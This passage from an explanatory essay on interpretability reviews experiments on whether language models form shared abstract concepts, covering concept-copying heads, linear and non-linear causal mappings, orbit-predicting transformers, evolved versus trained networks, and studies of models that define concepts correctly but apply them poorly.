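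The strongest evidence comes from moving a word's meaning between prompts in different languages. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and another to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads from the first prompt into the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead copied the outputs of function-vector heads between two translation prompts, the model translated the same word into a different language.

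So the separation between invariant and causal heads doesn't apply to everything a model represents. In these experiments, the representation of a word's meaning is shared across languages and determines the answer. The models carry the instruction about what to do with the word mostly separately, although the top concept-copying head in both Llama models is also the top function-vector head.

Copying by meaning may also work only over short distances. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about an item earlier in a long document. When the question described the item without repeating any of its main words, as "the pet" might describe a cat, models found it at least nine times in ten from 1,000 tokens away but almost never from 32,000. When the question used the exact word, one model still succeeded about nine times in ten at 32,000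 tokens and another at 128,000.

### Why the mapping needs limits

Causal tests such as these require researchers to specify which part of an activation holds the variable. Researchers often train a mapping to find it. The mapping translates an activation into a set of candidate variables. The researchers change one of these, then use the inverse mapping to turn the result back into an activation. If the model's answers then change as some algorithm predicts, this is supposed to show that the model implements the algorithm.

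If the mapping can be any function, the test shows nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any network can then be matched to almost any algorithm for the task it solves. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- one could list all the possible inputs;
- every layer has a different activation for each input;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
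- the network has enough neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Because no two inputs have the same activation, a flexible mapping can identify the input from its activation. It can then run the algorithm, compute the answer after the change, and produce an activation that leads to that answer. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the final activation into an output.

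Experiments show that such mappings are easy to train. In one task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm uses a variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear mapping, it matched Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. But the mapping failed on names it had not seen in training, and linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

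Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps, but isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows how a linear mapping can combine two unrelated directions into one false variable. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first records gender, −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and later layers don't use it. The second determines the verb, "is" if negative and "are" if positive. For any singular subject, the second number is −1. A sentence about a man gives (−2, −1), one about a woman gives (2, −1), and the model correctly outputs "is" for both.

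If the candidate variable is the sum of the two numbers, its value is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. Copying the woman's value into the man's sentence raises the sum by 4, and moving along this direction does so by adding 2 to each number. The result is (0, 1), so the model outputs "are". This makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model has no such rule.

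Sutter and colleagues found this false rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a more plausible false variable that seemed to record whether an addition carries a 1 to the tens column. Changing it could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. But after they removed the two dimensions their mapping had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They could also link the same signal to changes other than ten. The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that normal addition does not depend on those dimensions, though it is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

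### Which tests exclude an ordinary feature

The table shows how simplified versions of the candidates discussed so far do on four tests. "Transfer" means copying a variable's value from one surface form into another and getting the predicted answer. "Removal" means deleting the variable and finding that the model gets worse.

| Candidate | Similar across forms | Steers within one form | Transfer | Removal |
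|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for the word "opposite" | no | yes | no | yes |
| Function vector tied to one format | no | yes | no | yes |
| Invariant variable that nothing reads | yes | no | no | no |
| False variable made by the mapping | possibly | yes | possibly | no |
| Shared concept | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Similarity and steering, the two most common tests, together rule out the first three candidates if both test the same variable. They do not rule out the fourth, a false variable created by the mapping. Transfer and removal together rule out all four, so they are the better pair.

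When a researcher copies the variable from a French question about "petit" into an English question about "hot", the answer should become "cold". If it becomes "large", the researcher has moved an answer, not the relation. The variable should be copied at its normal strength, and any trained mapping should be tested on words and formats not used in its training. Removing the variable should harm answers in both languages, because otherwise a variable that matters only in English could pass. A backup circuit can hide the effect of removing a real concept, so a failed removal test is weaker evidence than a successful one.

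Few candidates have gone through both tests. The concept-copying heads come close, since the researchers moved word meanings between pairs of languages and showed that translation suffers without these heads. But the heads can carry the meanings of many words, so the result supports a shared encoding of word meanings rather than one particular concept. The addition mechanism in Llama also does well, because sums transfer between arithmetic and months in both directions, although the researchers fitted their mappings to each task separately. The evidence for concept vectors for relations such as "antonym" is less certain. These vectors transfer between formats when scaled to ten times their natural size, and Opiełka and colleagues do not report how the model performs without the heads that produce them.

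## Correct behaviour without a shared internal abstraction

Transfer and removal tests require access to a model's activations, but most judgements about what a model has learned rest on its answers. A model can answer correctly with many local rules that each work only for a narrow range of inputs. Three studies from 2025 describe networks that do one task very well but fail when something closely related changes. These studies are good evidence that performance alone is weak evidence of a shared abstraction, though showing that a network has no such abstraction at all is harder.

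### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

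They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true value at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

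They then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. When a simple algorithm made the predictions from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the right law every time.

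Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion seems too strong, because all five samples were random draws from one test set. A single set of inaccurate predictions could have produced all five formulas, since a search over sines, cosines and exponentials can fit errors in many ways. The experiment does show that fine-tuning failed to recover the correct force from a model that predicts orbits almost perfectly.

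### The inductive-bias probe

The force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some ways of extending limited data over others. Their inductive-bias probe measures whether a model extends new data according to the true state of the world. If the number of states is finite, it works like this:

- Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
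- Fine-tune the model on 100 inputs, each with the label of its state.
- Record the model's predictions for other inputs.
- Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that tracks the position should give them the same label every time. The sequence "right, right" ends at position 3, so its label should match theirs only about half the time.

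The probe gives one score for treating inputs in the same state alike and another for telling different states apart. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table shows the results for transformers trained to predict moves on this line and in the board game Othello.

| Task | Top prediction is a legal move | Treats same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|
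| Line with five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The transformers almost never predicted an illegal move, but their scores on the probe were mediocre. In Othello, a transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the pretrained one. But after a longer round of fine-tuning to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the one without pretraining 75%. So pretraining had left useful information about the board in the network that the probe did not detect.

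For the orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

In Othello, the models seemed to group boards partly by which moves were legal. A model fine-tuned to fill in the whole board often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The transformer was better at telling boards apart if their legal moves differed (0.63) than if they were the same (0.46). This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so the model still has to distinguish them to some extent.

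### Forces or ellipses

A model that fails a test for Newton's law might still have some other abstraction. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues presented the data and how much of it the model could process at once.

The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to read the coordinates from its token embeddings and got an R² of only 0.86. They suggest that a model with such an imprecise map can't compute distances, and therefore forces. But the model predicted positions extremely accurately, so it must have represented them precisely in some form, perhaps in later layers or in a way that a linear formula misses.

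Liu and colleagues then trained new models on plain numerical coordinates, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions a model could use and measured how well a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from the model's activations.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
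| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a model can work out the ellipse and continue it. With only two, it has to calculate the next step from the current motion, which is approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Acceleration is proportional to force, so a model limited to two positions almost has to compute something like the force. Every sun in this data also had the same mass, so these models didn't have to learn how force depends on the sun's mass.

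The model with 100 positions made better predictions. Its variables for the ellipse summarize a whole orbit in a few numbers, which is a good abstraction, though not the one Vafa and colleagues were looking for. However, Liu and colleagues read information from the activations without changing them, so we don't know which of these variables the models use.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems, along with the true force at 10 of the 450 points in each system, and had to predict the force at the other points. Most of the results were poor, although the models had surely read Newton's law many times. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to guess which law to apply.

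### One skull, two networks

The orbit experiments don't show what a network without a shared abstraction would look like inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel gives the complete picture. Plotting an internal neuron's output at every pixel also gives a picture of what that neuron computes.

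One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the parents' weights and sometimes added neurons to produce the next generation. Users arrived at an image of a skull this way without setting out to make one. The other network had the same architecture but started with random weights and learned through gradient descent to copy the skull almost exactly.

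The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were an irregular patchwork, and the two sides matched only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network computes one thing in several disconnected places and changing one thing disturbs others. They call the ideal alternative a unified factored representation.

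Changing one weight at a time showed how the evolved and trained networks differed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

A simpler case shows why changing weights can reveal a difference that outputs don't show. Suppose two networks both compute the distance of x from zero. The first computes |x| once and multiplies it by a weight of 1. The second has one part for negative numbers and another for positive numbers, each with its own weight of 1. Their outputs are identical for every x, so no test of those outputs can tell them apart. But if we raise one weight in each network to 1.2, the first network's output changes to 1.2 for both x = −1 and x = 1, while the second's changes for only one of them.

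To test whether the trained network looked disordered only because they had examined single neurons, the researchers used principal component analysis to examine directions instead, and also moved the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in sensible ways.

It's less clear that gradient descent caused the difference. Over many generations, people chose images they found interesting, which favours networks whose small changes produce interesting new images. The evolved network had therefore been selected for the property the researchers measured, while nothing in the other network's training rewarded it. Kumar and colleagues also mention an earlier result in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced larger, more bloated networks, so the fixed target may matter more than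 the method. They also point out that the evolved skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and suggest that the order in which a network learns things affects how well it can reuse them.

Language models learn from many examples of most rules, but the trained network learned from one picture, which it could copy without ever having to apply symmetry to a new case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they didn't test this.

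The evidence from large models is behavioural. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed three times to do the same with the words of a sentence.

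These examples suggest separate procedures but don't prove that they exist. GPT-3 might have used one mechanism for both sums and misread one of the quantities. GPT-4o sometimes changed "I am" to "You are", so its tendency to keep sentences grammatical may have overridden a procedure that worked for both lists. GPT-4's success could come from either a single general procedure or a larger set of local ones.

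Better evidence comes from inside a network trained on Othello moves. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found very specific rules in this network. One applied only if a player had just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 were occupied. A single general rule about lines of pieces would cover that case and many others.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so teachers accept a good definition as evidence that a student has understood. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) show in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference often fails for language models. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

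The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. They got 40% of the producing and editing tasks wrong. They misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this error rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions were, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then to classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The rate was less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers.

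Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but a model might instead have a single variable for rhyme and be bad at finding a word that rhymes and also fits the sentence. The study didn't measure how often people who give a correct definition make the same mistakes, and it didn't look at activations. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing a candidate variable for "rhyme" and checking whether the model's definition, poems and judgements all change.

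### Many traces and no single variable

A more general reason to expect fragments is that evidence about one event can be scattered across the training data. A regional drought, for example, leaves traces in grain prices, parish records, letters, songs and studies of tree rings, and a language model may train on a few of each. Every passage changes the weights a little, and nothing forces these changes to build one variable. The model could then answer questions about prices, migration and tree rings because many weak traces favour the right answers, without any variable that represents the drought. If most knowledge is like this, researchers would learn more from studying how different parts of the data shaped the network than from searching its activations for concepts.

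An abstraction can be spread over many neurons, since a single direction can involve every neuron in a layer. Sparse autoencoders also find features that look abstract. People who favour the argument from traces reply that such features may only track words about a thing. For example, a gender feature that affects the choice of pronouns may have no connection with what the model has learned about eggs and sperm. Since the model's task is to predict words, a feature for pronouns can still be an important part of how it works. A useful test of the reply is to change the gender feature and see whether the model's answers about biology change too.

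The most persuasive objection is that a model benefits from reuse. It has to work out when a drought is relevant to the text, and once it has a variable for that, later computations can read it instead of building incomplete copies. This is a version of the argument from compression, and the evidence for it is mixed. Models trained on two copies of English never connected them, while Claude 3.5 Haiku used largely the same features for opposites in three languages.

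We also shouldn't expect a model that has a concept to draw every inference from it. A person who understands droughts doesn't always have every consequence of one in mind. If a model fails to connect a drought with the price of leather, it may still have the concept of drought and just not have made that inference.

### Rules for invented languages

If models had learned only local patterns of words, they should fail when a task makes those patterns misleading. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, using descriptions of invented languages that break common patterns of real ones. "Stochastic parrot" refers to the view that language models only recombine superficial patterns in their training text. The prompts described the rules but gave no examples of correct output. The researchers also searched several large training collections for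 phrases from the tasks and found no sign that the models had seen them.

GPT-4o, Qwen with written reasoning, Qwen without it, OLMo and Llama each produced 50 answers per task. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt required a story in a new language built from these pairs. Another listed the same pairs but required an ordinary English story. If models merely repeated what was in the prompt, both stories should contain many rare pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs when it was supposed to use them and 0.2% when it was not. Llama, which had no instruction tuning, hardly used them in either case.

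In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb. When the prompt also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in all five models.

The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In one task, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future tense in the second, while "-jx" marked the present in the first and the past in the second. To translate a past-tense verb, the model had to replace "-qw" with "-jx", since copying "-qw" would put the verb in the future tense. This task had about 15 such rules. All five models got closer to the right answer than random strings did, but that is a low bar because the answer shared some letters with the prompt.

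A harder version used digits and punctuation marks, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65, and some of its answers were exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen did far worse without written reasoning.

These results are strong evidence against the view that models only repeat familiar sequences of words, but weaker evidence for shared internal variables. When Qwen reasons in writing, it can look up one rule at a time and write down the result, so it doesn't have to represent the whole translation at once. Zimmerman and colleagues didn't examine activations either, and they say their results don't identify the abstractions involved. Familiar patterns also continued to influence the models. Listing the rare pairs slightly raised their frequency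 in every system, even when the prompt asked for ordinary English.

### Both patterns in one model

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. It used the rare letter pairs only when the instructions called for them, but it failed to replace the words at given positions in a sentence and often misused concepts that it could define. Far more capable models have come out since, so these error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The mixed results don't contradict each other, because every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector, which means a shared variable and several local rules can all influence one answer.

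Suppose a model has a general mechanism for addition and a local rule for familiar questions about office supplies. Either is enough to answer those questions correctly. The table shows what would happen if a researcher removed them.

| Question | Nothing removed | General mechanism removed | Local rule removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | right | right | right | wrong |
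| Unfamiliar objects | right | wrong | right | wrong |

If 90% of the test questions were about office supplies, removing the general mechanism would lower accuracy by only 10 percentage points, even though it can answer every question by itself. Average accuracy can therefore make a shared variable look unimportant. Researchers need to report the effect for each kind of question and remove suspected local rules both separately and together with the shared variable.

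Copying the internal value for a sum from one kind of question into another would show which kinds share a variable. The results might look like this:

| Copied from | Into office supplies | Into months | Into poultry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | works | works | fails |
| Months | works | works | fails |
| Poultry | fails | fails | works |

This pattern would suggest that the model has one variable for office supplies and months and a separate one for poultry, which a single score for the whole model would not show.

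Llama 3.1 8B still got some questions right after researchers switched off its shared addition neurons, and those questions would be a good place to look for local rules. In the orbit model with 100 past positions, the variables for the ellipse and for the force are both readable from the activations. Researchers could remove them one at a time to help show whether the model's predictions depend on one or both.
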